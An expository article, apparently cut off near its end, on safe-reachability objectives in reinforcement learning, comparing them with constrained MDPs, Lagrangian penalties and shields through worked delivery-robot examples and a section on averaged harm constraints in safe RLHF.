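# Safe-reachability objectives in reinforcement learning, and how they differ from constrained-reward formulations

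## Background: reward, constraints and specifications in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical scores, called rewards, for the results. Its task is usually to collect as much reward as it can. Under a safe-reachability objective, or reach-avoid objective, the agent must instead reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way, usually with a stated probability. Two other formulations aim at much the same tasks. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds a limit on expected cost, while a shield blocks dangerous actions before the agent can carry them out. All three can lead to the same behaviour, but the results can also differ on quite simple problems.

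### States, policies and returns

A delivery robot in an office building might have to bring a parcel to a loading dock without hitting anyone. The standard model for a task like this is the Markov decision process (MDP), covered in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's main textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018).

An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. For the robot, this means its position and speed, its battery charge, and the positions of nearby people. The actions are what the robot can do, such as turning, braking or rolling forward. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s. This chance must depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier,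 and the designer has to define the state so that this holds. For example, if a pedestrian's walking direction affects where she will be in a second, the state has to include her direction.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also use the past. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from that one run. The total reward along a trajectory is the return, and most work uses a discounted version of it:

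r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step after the first. Suppose the robot earns 1 on reaching the dock and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Arriving on the first step gives a return of 1, on the third step 0.81, and on the thirtieth about 0.05. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, but it also makes the robot hurry, even if the designer doesn't care about speed. The opposite problem can arise without discounting. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and it shows no improvement, presumably because an escape after a million steps earns as much as an escape after ten.

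When a run ends, for example because the robot docks, the process by convention enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and in which every reward is zero. The same formula then covers both runs that end and runs that continue forever.

The value v(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Values obey the Bellman equation:

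v(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)]

The sum runs over all actions a and next states s′, and r(s,a,s′) is the expected reward for that transition. The value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to. In an empty corridor where the robot rolls forward, the state next to the dock has value 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Many learning algorithms repeatedly adjust their estimates of v until the two sides of the equation are equal.

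### The price of a collision

Nothing in the setup so far discourages the robot from hitting people. The obvious fix is to subtract something from the reward when it does, and Sutton and Barto suggest negative rewards for a robot that bumps into things. This practice rests on what Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to confirm or reject it.

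Even where it does hold, the designer must choose how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and the robot's behaviour depends on that choice. With a low penalty, the robot goes through the crowded lobby because that route is quicker. With a higher penalty, it takes the long way round, and with a very high one it may stop delivering altogether.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that designers of self-driving cars usually set the collision penalty by hand as a negative number, though some scale it with the speed of impact or with who gets hit. For example, the reward in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 10 for arriving and −5 for colliding, plus further rewards for progress and speed. If we ignore those further rewards and suppose that a crash ends the trip, a policy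 that crashes with probability q earns 10(1 − q) − 5q on average, which is positive whenever q is below two thirds. A parked car earns 0, so this reward ranks a car that crashes on every second trip above one that never leaves, and rewards for progress widen the gap. The designers surely did not mean this as a view on acceptable crash rates, but the agent optimises only the reward it is given.

Other published rewards have similar flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed published driving rewards and found nine for which they could calculate the return of two simple trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to the trip that ended in a crash than to staying parked.

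They then put a finer question to all nine: how rarely must a car crash before the reward favours driving over staying parked? Write G for the return of a trip. The break-even point is the success probability p at which

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where crashing hardly matters. The figures for human drivers are rough, but a factor of 2000 leaves room for a good deal of error.

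One problem with simply raising the crash penalty is that an agent crashes constantly early in training. Under a realistic penalty, it correctly learns not to drive and never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, while keeping the reward that defines the task fixed. This seems sensible, but the designer still has to know the true value. In practice, designers tend to use trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the learned policy satisfied them.

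Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trace the difficulty to the penalty weight itself, which sets how two quantities trade off but not the level either will reach. That level is usually what people care about ("at most one collision in ten thousand trips"), and finding a weight that produces it can take many full training runs. In one task outside reinforcement learning, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, the search took seven. Weights also make accountability harder, because lowering one looks like ordinary tuning, whereas lowering a stated safety level is a visible decision. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to weights in general, and a weight may be just what the designer wants for soft preferences such as a smoother ride.

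More tuning does not always help, because in some constrained problems no weight makes the desired policy the only optimal one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both of two rewards, or move right, which earns +1 on the first and −1 on the second. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 on both. The goal is to maximise the average first reward while keeping the average second reward at or above zero. If three quarters of runs start on the left, the best policy there is to stay with probability two thirds and move otherwise. Suppose the two rewards are instead added together, with a weight λ on the second. Moving is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves when λ is below 1 and always stays when it is above 1. When λ is exactly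 1, the two-thirds policy is optimal, but so is every other policy.

With neural networks the problem can be worse still, because the trade-off between the two quantities may be non-convex. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit. But if a weighted sin x is added to the objective instead, every weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x much further below the limit than necessary.

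### Safety and liveness

The robot's task combines a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens, with a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls bringing both terms to program verification in a 1977 paper. Earlier proofs had shown that a program terminates and that it gives the right answer if it does. Lamport needed broader notions because few programs made of several interacting processes are supposed to terminate.

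Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. When a run violates a safety property, there is some identifiable moment after which no continuation can repair it. Once the robot has hit someone, that run has failed, whatever comes next. With a liveness property no moment is ever final in this way, because every unfinished run still has some continuation that satisfies the property. A robot that has not docked by noon may dock at one o'clock. (Add a deadline, and "dock by noon" becomes a safety property, since at noon the failure is plain.)

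Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples is "until", which requires that an event of one kind eventually happens and that every event before it is of another kind. The delivery robot's task has this form, because the robot must eventually dock and must move without contact until it does.

Safety and liveness (reaching the goal) are each easy to achieve alone. A robot can stay safe by remaining parked, and it can probably reach its dock by driving straight there, even if it hits people on the way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation about robots in general, and note that research on learning-based control had paid far more attention to safety than to liveness. The difficulty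 is getting both from one policy on the same run.

### Three formulations and where they came from

A constrained MDP (CMDP) tracks collisions as a separate cost instead of including them in the reward. The robot maximises its expected reward for deliveries while keeping its expected total cost within a budget, for example 0.01 collisions per run. The designer sets this limit directly in collisions and doesn't have to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. Because the budget applies to an average, it allows a robot to hit one person in every hundred runs, or ten people in one run out of a thousand. A parked robot also meets the budget, so any incentive to reach the dock has to come from the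 reward.

CMDPs grew out of operations research, the mathematics of managing factories, inventories and fleets, where researchers began solving MDPs by linear programming in 1960. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, treats a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes as the starting point for MDPs with added constraints. One of the book's applications was deciding when to replace equipment. A manager with many machines would naturally want to limit long-run averages, which may partly explain the form of the CMDP budget.

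A safe-reachability objective defines the requirement as an event rather than a sum. The designer lists the target states and the unsafe states, then asks for a policy under which the robot reaches a target state before entering any unsafe one, with probability at least 0.99, say. Each run either succeeds or fails, and no number of quick deliveries makes up for a collision. Nothing else about the run counts, so unless the designer adds a deadline or a further objective, a robot that takes an hour does as well as one that takes a minute.

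Researchers in program verification and control theory both arrived at this kind of requirement. Those in program verification express it in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. Control theorists study it through reachability analysis, which computes the starting states from which a controller can steer a system to its target without failing along the way. The classical method, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, solves a differential equation over a grid of states. Its memory use and computing time grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about five continuous variables. A robot arm or a drone easily exceeds that, which is why researchers are interested in learning an approximate answer instead.

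A shield leaves the agent's objective unchanged and checks its actions against a safety requirement, replacing those that violate it. If a delivery robot's policy chooses to roll forward when a person is in the way, the shield makes the robot brake instead. The policy can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, provided that the shield is right about which actions are dangerous. An ordinary safety shield does not ensure that the robot delivers the parcel. A shield that only let the robot stand still would be perfectly safe, so a useful shield must also be permissive, meaning that it blocks few actions it could have allowed. Shields descend from program synthesis, in which a computer constructs a program from a logical specification of what the program must do. They remain closely linked to temporal logic. Wachi and colleagues mention shielding as one of the methods that become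 possible once a designer writes the safety constraint in a formal language.

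## What a safe-reachability specification requires of a policy

A safe-reachability specification starts from two sets of states, the goal set G and the unsafe set F. For the delivery robot, G might be every state in which it is at the loading dock, and F every state in which it touches a person. The two sets don't overlap, and most states are in neither.

### Reaching the goal first

Let T_G be the first time at which a run enters G, and T_F the first time at which it enters F. If the run never enters a set, the corresponding time is infinite. The run succeeds if

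T_G < ∞ and T_G < T_F

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu et al., 2026) defines success this way. In its motivating example, which is close to the robot's task, a warehouse vehicle has to reach a loading dock without hitting workers who move unpredictably. The first condition is redundant, since T_G must be finite to be smaller than T_F, and *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum et al., 2026) gives only the second. But stating the first makes it clear that a run can fail without any accident, as when a robot wanders the building forever.

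The reach-avoid probability of a policy, from a given start state, is the probability that its run succeeds. In temporal logic, the formula for success is

¬F U G

or "not unsafe until goal". The operator U is the "until" of Alpern and Schneider's example: in a U b, b must eventually become true, and a must be true at every moment before that. The everyday word is looser. Someone who promises to wait until the bus comes has not promised that a bus will come, whereas the logical formula is false if it never does.

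Logicians have a separate operator, "weak until", for the looser meaning. PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of temporal-logic formulas, supports both operators. According to PRISM's manual page *The P operator*, "a weak-until b" also holds if a stays true forever. A robot that stays parked in a safe state therefore satisfies "not unsafe weak-until goal", which keeps the safety requirement but drops the liveness requirement that the robot reach the goal. With the ordinary "until", the formula agrees with the definition by hitting times. PRISM's *Property specification* includes an example of the same form as ¬F U G, described as "the probability that process 1 terminates before process 2 does".

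### A robot with three choices

Suppose that the robot stands at the mailroom door, the start state, and has three actions:

- "Corridor" sends it through a crowded corridor. In one step it reaches G with probability 0.90 and F with probability 0.10.
- "Wait" leaves it where it is.
- "Detour" takes it to a second state, a quiet service passage, where all it can do is keep going. Each step in the passage reaches G with probability 0.20 and F with probability 0.01, and otherwise the robot is still in the passage.

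Both G and F are absorbing, so the run is over once the robot has docked or hit someone.

The corridor has a reach-avoid probability of 0.90, and waiting forever has one of 0. For the detour, let x be the probability of reaching G before F from the passage. On the next step the robot either docks, with probability 0.20, or is still in the passage with probability 0.79, in which case its prospects are what they were before. So

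x = 0.20 + 0.79x, which gives x = 0.20/0.21 ≈ 0.952

The same reasoning gives the detour's collision risk: y = 0.01 + 0.79y, so y = 0.01/0.21 ≈ 0.048. The probabilities of collision and of reaching the goal add up to 1 because the chance of still being in the passage after n steps, 0.79ⁿ, approaches 0 as n grows. Each step in the passage has a tenth of the corridor's collision risk, but the robot needs nearly five such steps on average, so the detour's total risk is about half the corridor's.

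### After arrival, and by when

The formula ¬F U G places no condition on a run after it enters G. A robot that reaches the dock safely and then rolls back into a worker still satisfies the formula. Omidi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that G and F are absorbing, as in the example above. This is reasonable for a task that ends on arrival, but many systems keep moving after they reach G.

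Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, study a stricter task in which the system must reach the target safely and then remain there. A vehicle can reach its target safely and still fail this task if it enters too fast to brake before leaving again. They reduce the task to an ordinary reach-avoid problem by finding the part of the target in which the system can remain forever despite any disturbance up to a given size, and treating only that part as the target. They prove that the start states from which the system can safely reach this part are exactly those from which it can complete the reach-avoid-stay task. The controller has to switch policies on arrival, because the policy for reaching the target doesn't guarantee safety afterwards.

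A similar change of goal works if the designer doesn't mind the robot leaving the dock, so long as it never hits anyone. G should then contain only the dock states from which the robot can keep out of F forever.

The formula also sets no deadline, so the policy may reach the goal at any finite time. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) sets one because engineers often have limited time to achieve an objective. Temporal logic can express a deadline with a bounded "until". *Probabilistic Computation-Tree Logic (PCTL)* (Kfoury, 2018) explains that this operator requires the second condition to hold within n steps, and the first to hold in every state before then.

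A deadline can change which route is better. If the robot has n steps in total, it spends one on getting to the passage, and the detour succeeds in time with probability

(0.20/0.21)(1 − 0.79ⁿ⁻¹)

This is 0.896 for thirteen steps and 0.908 for fourteen. The robot should take the corridor with thirteen steps or fewer left, and the detour with fourteen or more. The best action at the mailroom door now depends on the time left as well as on the state, so the policy must keep track of time.

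Reaching a target by a deadline is also a different requirement from being there at the deadline. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the two as separate standard tasks. A system that arrives at a rendezvous early and then drifts off meets the first requirement but fails the second. Authors sometimes blur this distinction. Kariotoglou and colleagues write in their abstract that the system reaches its target "at a given time", but their definition allows any time up to the deadline. Hirsch and colleagues also let the target and the obstacles move, which matters for a robot among people.

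### How strong a guarantee

The designer must also decide how reliably the policy has to succeed. The usual requirements give different verdicts on the robot's three choices:

| Requirement | Corridor | Wait | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on every run | fails | fails | fails |
| Success with probability 1 | fails | fails | fails |
| Success with probability at least 0.95 | fails | fails | meets |
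| Success with probability at least 0.90 | meets | fails | meets |
| Highest attainable probability of success | fails | fails | meets |
| Probability of ever entering F at most 0.05 | fails | meets | meets |

Control theorists who want success on every run usually treat uncertainty as an opponent. In the work of Chenevert and colleagues, the policy must reach the target safely under every possible sequence of bounded disturbances, however unlikely. This requirement suits disturbances such as wind with a known maximum strength. The delivery robot cannot meet it, because an opponent who could choose the outcomes would choose a collision.

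Success with probability 1 is a slightly weaker requirement than success on every run. Suppose the passage were empty of people, so that each step reached G with probability 0.20 and otherwise left the robot in the passage. The detour would then succeed with probability 1, because the probability that the robot is still in the passage after n steps, 0.80ⁿ, shrinks to zero as n grows. But the robot could still stay in the passage forever, so the detour would not succeed on every run.

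Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu (2017), in *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, give several reasons for asking for probability 1. Some applications need it, such as a randomised scheduler that must let every thread of a program make progress. They also argue that a lower threshold is hard to choose well, because any model simplifies and its probabilities are imprecise. With probability 1, by contrast, it matters only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. (Their systems have imperfect sensors, so a policy has to rely on beliefs about the state.)

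The example supports their point about imprecision. If the true chance of a collision on each step of the passage is 0.011 instead of 0.01, and the chance of docking is still 0.20, the detour succeeds with probability 0.20/0.211 ≈ 0.948. An error of 0.001 is therefore enough to violate a requirement of 0.95. But if the requirement is probability 1, someone still has to judge whether a collision is impossible or merely rare. A collision will seldom be impossible for a robot among people, and when it is possible, a policy can only meet a threshold below 1.

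The threshold can be strict or non-strict. Pan and colleagues require a probability of at least p, while *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) requires a probability greater than p within a fixed horizon. At p = 0.90, the corridor satisfies only the "at least p" requirement. The difference hardly matters in practice because the probabilities are so rough, but it can matter in proofs.

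Asking for the highest attainable probability avoids having to choose p, but then no other consideration can outweigh even a tiny gain in reliability. The robot would take the detour even if the detour succeeded with probability 0.9001 and took all afternoon.

Omidi and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching G before F, subject to a cap on the probability of ever entering F. A success threshold of p already keeps the probability of a collision before arrival at or below 1 − p, but that allowance also covers runs that never arrive. A designer may well consider a collision much worse than a lost parcel, and a separate cap allows a different limit for each. If G is not absorbing, the cap also covers collisions after delivery, which the reach-avoid event does not include.

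A risk limit can be hard to satisfy without giving up on the goal. The robot can take the detour if the limit is 0.05, but at 0.02 both routes are too risky. Waiting is then the only one of the three choices that satisfies the limit, although a policy with randomness and memory could do better.

### Where the guarantee has to hold

A reach-avoid probability depends on the start state, so the designer must also specify which start states count. If the only start state is the mailroom door, there is no choice to make. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, consider a set of possible start states because sensor noise can leave the true one uncertain. They require the lowest reach-avoid probability in the set to meet the threshold.

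Requiring a success probability on average over start states is much weaker than requiring it from every start state. If half of all runs start where the policy succeeds with probability 1, and half where it succeeds with probability 0.80, the average is 0.90. The policy would meet an average requirement of 0.90, but anyone working near the worse starting point would face a 20% chance of failure on each run that begins there.

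Pan and colleagues go further and require the policy to meet the threshold from every state where some policy can. This rules out a policy that does well from the mailroom but drives recklessly in some rarely visited wing, where its mistakes barely affect the overall figure. From the remaining states, the policy should make success as likely as possible while also aiming to keep costs low. At p = 0.96, for example, the threshold doesn't apply at the robot's start state, because the best option there gives only 0.952, but the robot should still prefer the detour to the corridor.

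The reach-avoid set is the set of states from which some policy meets the objective. In the example, it contains the start state, the passage and G when p = 0.95, but only G when p = 0.96.

This set cannot be computed by finding the states from which the system can reach G and the states from which it can stay out of F, then taking the states on both lists. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons, which are easiest to see in a system without randomness.

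A state is in the reach-avoid set only if a single policy can reach the target from it without entering an unsafe state on the way. If a drone is on a rooftop and its only route to the landing pad crosses a no-fly zone, it can reach the pad by flying through the zone, or avoid the zone by staying on the roof. No flight does both, so the rooftop is not in the reach-avoid set.

The opposite error is also possible, because a system may be able to reach its goal safely even though it can't stay safe forever. Hsu and colleagues mention a rule that an autonomous car must not enter an intersection before reaching a point where conflicting traffic can see it. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before the intersection (F) but will pass the visible point (G) on the way. The car is bound to enter F, so its state is not in the set of states that can stay safe. But it reaches G first, so its state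 is in the reach-avoid set.

A test problem in the same paper shows how large this second error can be. A point moves steadily up a rectangle and can steer only left or right. It must reach a target box without touching three obstacles or leaving the rectangle. Because the point can't stop, it will eventually hit an obstacle or leave the rectangle, so no state is safe forever and the intersection of the two lists is empty. An engineer who required permanent safety would conclude that the task was impossible, even though the point can steer safely into the box from many positions.

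### Computing the best probability

Kariotoglou and colleagues write the success of a run as a sum over time steps. The term for step j is 1 if the run is in G at step j and was in neither G nor F at any earlier step, and 0 otherwise. At most one term can be 1, so the expected value of the sum is the reach-avoid probability. The terms depend on the past only through whether the run has already entered G or F. Once it has, its outcome can't change, and until then the current state contains everything that matters.

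This leads to a Bellman equation for the maximal reach-avoid probability V(s), the best that any policy can achieve from state s:

- V(s) = 1 if s is in G
- V(s) = 0 if s is in F
- V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) otherwise

The sum runs over next states s′, so the value of an undecided state is the expected value of its successor under the best action. This equation contains no rewards or discount factor, unlike the one for expected return. (Hsu and colleagues use another Bellman equation, which works with distances to G and F instead of probabilities.) With a deadline, V also depends on the number of steps left, and one can compute it backwards from the final step, where V is 1 in G and 0 everywhere else.

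Without a deadline V appears on both sides, and the equation may have more than one solution. For the robot's start state it reads

V(start) = max{0.90, V(start), V(passage)}

where the middle term comes from waiting. V(passage) is 0.952, as before. Setting V(start) to 0.952 satisfies the equation, but so does 0.97, or 1. If we wrongly assume that the start state is worth 1, waiting there seems to be worth 1 as well, and nothing in the equation contradicts this.

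The true value is the smallest solution. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the standard way to find it, which starts with V = 1 on the goal and 0 everywhere else and applies the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, V(s) is the highest probability of success within n steps. In the example, V(start) is therefore 0.90 for the first thirteen rounds, rises to 0.908 in the fourteenth, and then climbs towards 0.952. If the computation instead starts with 1 everywhere outside F, V(start) stays at 1.

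End components cause the difficulty. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) uses this term for groups of states in which some policy can keep the system forever.

The equation has a single solution if G and F are the only end components. Here the start state is also an end component because of the "wait" action. Researchers usually collapse each end component into a single state before solving the equation, as *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does. For the robot, this means deleting "wait".

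When the only aim is to maximise the reach-avoid probability in a finite MDP, a stationary deterministic policy is enough. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites a textbook result that one such policy maximises the probability of reaching a set of states from every start state at once. The result carries over to reach-avoid problems if we make F absorbing, because a run can then reach G only by getting there before F. Pan and colleagues ask for a threshold to be met at every state where some policy can meet it, and the result implies that a single policy can meet it at all of those states.

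Choosing any action with the highest value does not always produce this policy. At the robot's start state, "wait" and "detour" both attain the maximum of 0.952, since a robot that waits once can still take the detour afterwards. But a stationary policy that chooses "wait" will choose it every time, so its reach-avoid probability is 0. The policy must break ties in favour of an action that makes progress towards G. With additional aims, an optimal stationary policy may not exist. Omidi and colleagues show that every stationary policy may fall short of the best when there is a cap on entering F, and Zeitler and colleagues show that there may be no best policy at all when there is a reward to maximise.

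## How a constrained-reward formulation encodes the same task

Formally, a CMDP adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost c(s) ≥ 0 for each state, and a budget d. The problem is to find the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

among all policies that satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ)] ≤ d

Both sums run over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The expectations average over the start state, drawn from a fixed distribution μ, and everything that can happen afterwards. The details vary between authors. For example, *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) gives the cost its own discount factor, while *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the cost undiscounted.

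The usual way to express a reach-avoid task in this form is to give a reward of 1 for entering G and a cost of 1 for entering F. In the delivery example a run ends when the robot docks or hits someone, so it collects at most one of the two, and only once. With γ = 0.9, the robot's three choices have these values:

| Choice | Discounted reward | Discounted cost | Reach-avoid probability | Collision probability |
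|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.623 | 0.028 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

The corridor's cost is 0.09 rather than 0.10 because the cost applies to the state the robot reaches after its first step, so it is multiplied by γ once. The reward applies to the step itself. The detour yields less reward than the corridor, although it succeeds more often, because the robot arrives later.

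### Two ways to solve it

If the transition probabilities are known and there are not too many states, a CMDP is a linear program. Let ρ(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Non-negative numbers ρ(s,a) are the frequencies of some policy exactly when they balance at every state s′:

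Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s,a) p(s′|s,a)

The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The solver maximises the reward subject to these equations and the budget, then recovers the policy by dividing ρ(s,a) by the total frequency of s. For a robot that always takes the detour, the frequency z of the passage satisfies z = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.79z, so z is about 3.11. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0.01 × 3.11, which gives the 0.028 in the table.

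In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Chow, Nachum and colleagues give the undiscounted version of this program for runs that are certain to end. They note that it requires a lot of computation when there are many states, and that it's unclear how to extend it to an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities.

Learning agents therefore mostly use the Lagrangian method, which replaces the budget with a penalty. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r − λc, where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ if the resulting policy exceeds the budget and lowers λ if the policy stays below it. This works like the hand-tuned collision penalty, except that the designer chooses the allowed level of cost and the algorithm searches for the weight.

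In the example, the corridor is worth 0.90 − 0.09λ, the detour 0.623 − 0.028λ, and waiting 0. The corridor is best while λ is below about 4.5, the detour between 4.5 and 22.2, and waiting above that. With a budget of 0.03, λ settles near 4.5, where the two routes tie. The optimal policy takes the corridor in about 3% of runs, which uses up the budget the detour leaves over. But, as in the earlier two-state example, every other mixture of the two routes scores equally well at that λ, so the algorithm needs another way to find the right one, such as averaging the policies it passed through.

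Chow and colleagues note that this method can become numerically unstable as it alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, that a good starting value for λ is hard to guess, and that the policies produced along the way may exceed the budget. The last point matters if the robot trains among people. However, the non-convexity of neural networks may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) proved for a problem of this type that the gap between the constrained optimum and the best Lagrangian value becomes arbitrarily small if the class of policies is rich enough.

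### Reaching is rewarded, not required

A robot that never moves meets every safety budget, even zero, so only the reward can make it move. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) included such a policy among the baselines for a robot arm that had to touch a target without hitting itself. The stationary arm had no collisions but reached no targets, while an arm that moved at random collided with itself in 30% of episodes.

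A tight budget can make something close to this policy optimal. Suppose the designer allows 0.02 collisions per run and discounts neither reward nor cost. The detour has a collision risk of 0.048, so the robot can't take it in every run. The best policy takes the detour in 42% of runs and stays at the mailroom door in the rest, which delivers 40% of the parcels. The robot must choose at random once and remember the choice, because if it chose again at every step it would eventually set off. If the designer had instead required a 0.95 chance of delivery and a collision risk of at most 0.02, they would have learned that no policy can meet both requirements. Solving the CMDP just returns an optimal policy, and the designer has to notice that the reward is low.

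A very high penalty has the same effect, as Paternain and colleagues also warn. In the example, any λ above 22.2 keeps the robot at the door.

### Safe runs can offset dangerous ones

Because the budget applies to an average over start states, low risk in one place leaves room for high risk in another. Suppose that half of all runs start at the mailroom door and half at a side door, from which the robot can reach the dock in one step with no risk. The reward has γ = 0.9 as before, the cost is undiscounted, and the budget is 0.05. If the robot takes the corridor whenever it starts at the mailroom, its expected cost is

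0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

This is within the budget, and the corridor yields more reward than the detour, so the optimal CMDP policy takes the corridor on every mailroom run. If all runs started at the mailroom, the same budget would allow the corridor in fewer than 5% of them, and the risk per run would be 0.05. Opening a risk-free side door has therefore doubled the risk on each run that starts at the mailroom.

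A designer can set a separate reach-avoid threshold for each start state, but the standard CMDP constraint does not allow this. Zhou and colleagues, who work on self-driving cars, worry about a similar problem within runs, where a policy can behave dangerously in rarely visited states because those states hardly affect the average.

Language model fine-tuning now uses this formulation at large scale. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then fine-tunes the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the expected harm score over prompts and responses below a limit. The prompts correspond to start states. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this combination of an expected-cost constraint and an adjustable multiplier as a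 representative approach.

Averaging is a bigger problem here than in the robot example, because harm scores can be negative. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". A robot run can score no lower than zero, but a very safe response can have a negative score that offsets a harmful one. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average score was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. The number of unsafe responses did fall when they penalised only the positive part of each score, so that safe responses could not offset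 unsafe ones.

Several later methods don't solve this problem because they address a different one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) provides a statistical guarantee that the trained model satisfies the constraint, but the constraint is still on an average. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep the language model's weights unchanged and use r − λc to choose among its responses. They prove that the expected harm never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the right multiplier. This takes less computation than retraining, but it still uses the same multiplier for every prompt.

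*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that the average is inadequate where rare, severe harm matters. It compares whole distributions, requiring that the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This controls how often bad responses occur, but not which prompts produce them. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) address that problem most directly in *Every Sample Counts* by imposing the constraint on each training example, with a separate multiplier for each. This reduced the largest violations in their tests on small language models, mostly without loss of performance. Because the constraint is too hard to satisfy on some examples, the method also learns where to relax the limit, subject to a penalty that the designer sets.

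### Counting unsafe steps

The cost adds up unsafe steps, whereas a safe-reachability specification asks only whether there were any. The two agree at zero, since, as *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) notes, an episode's total cost is zero exactly when none of its states violates the requirement. For larger values the relation is looser. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Markov's inequality gives

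P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

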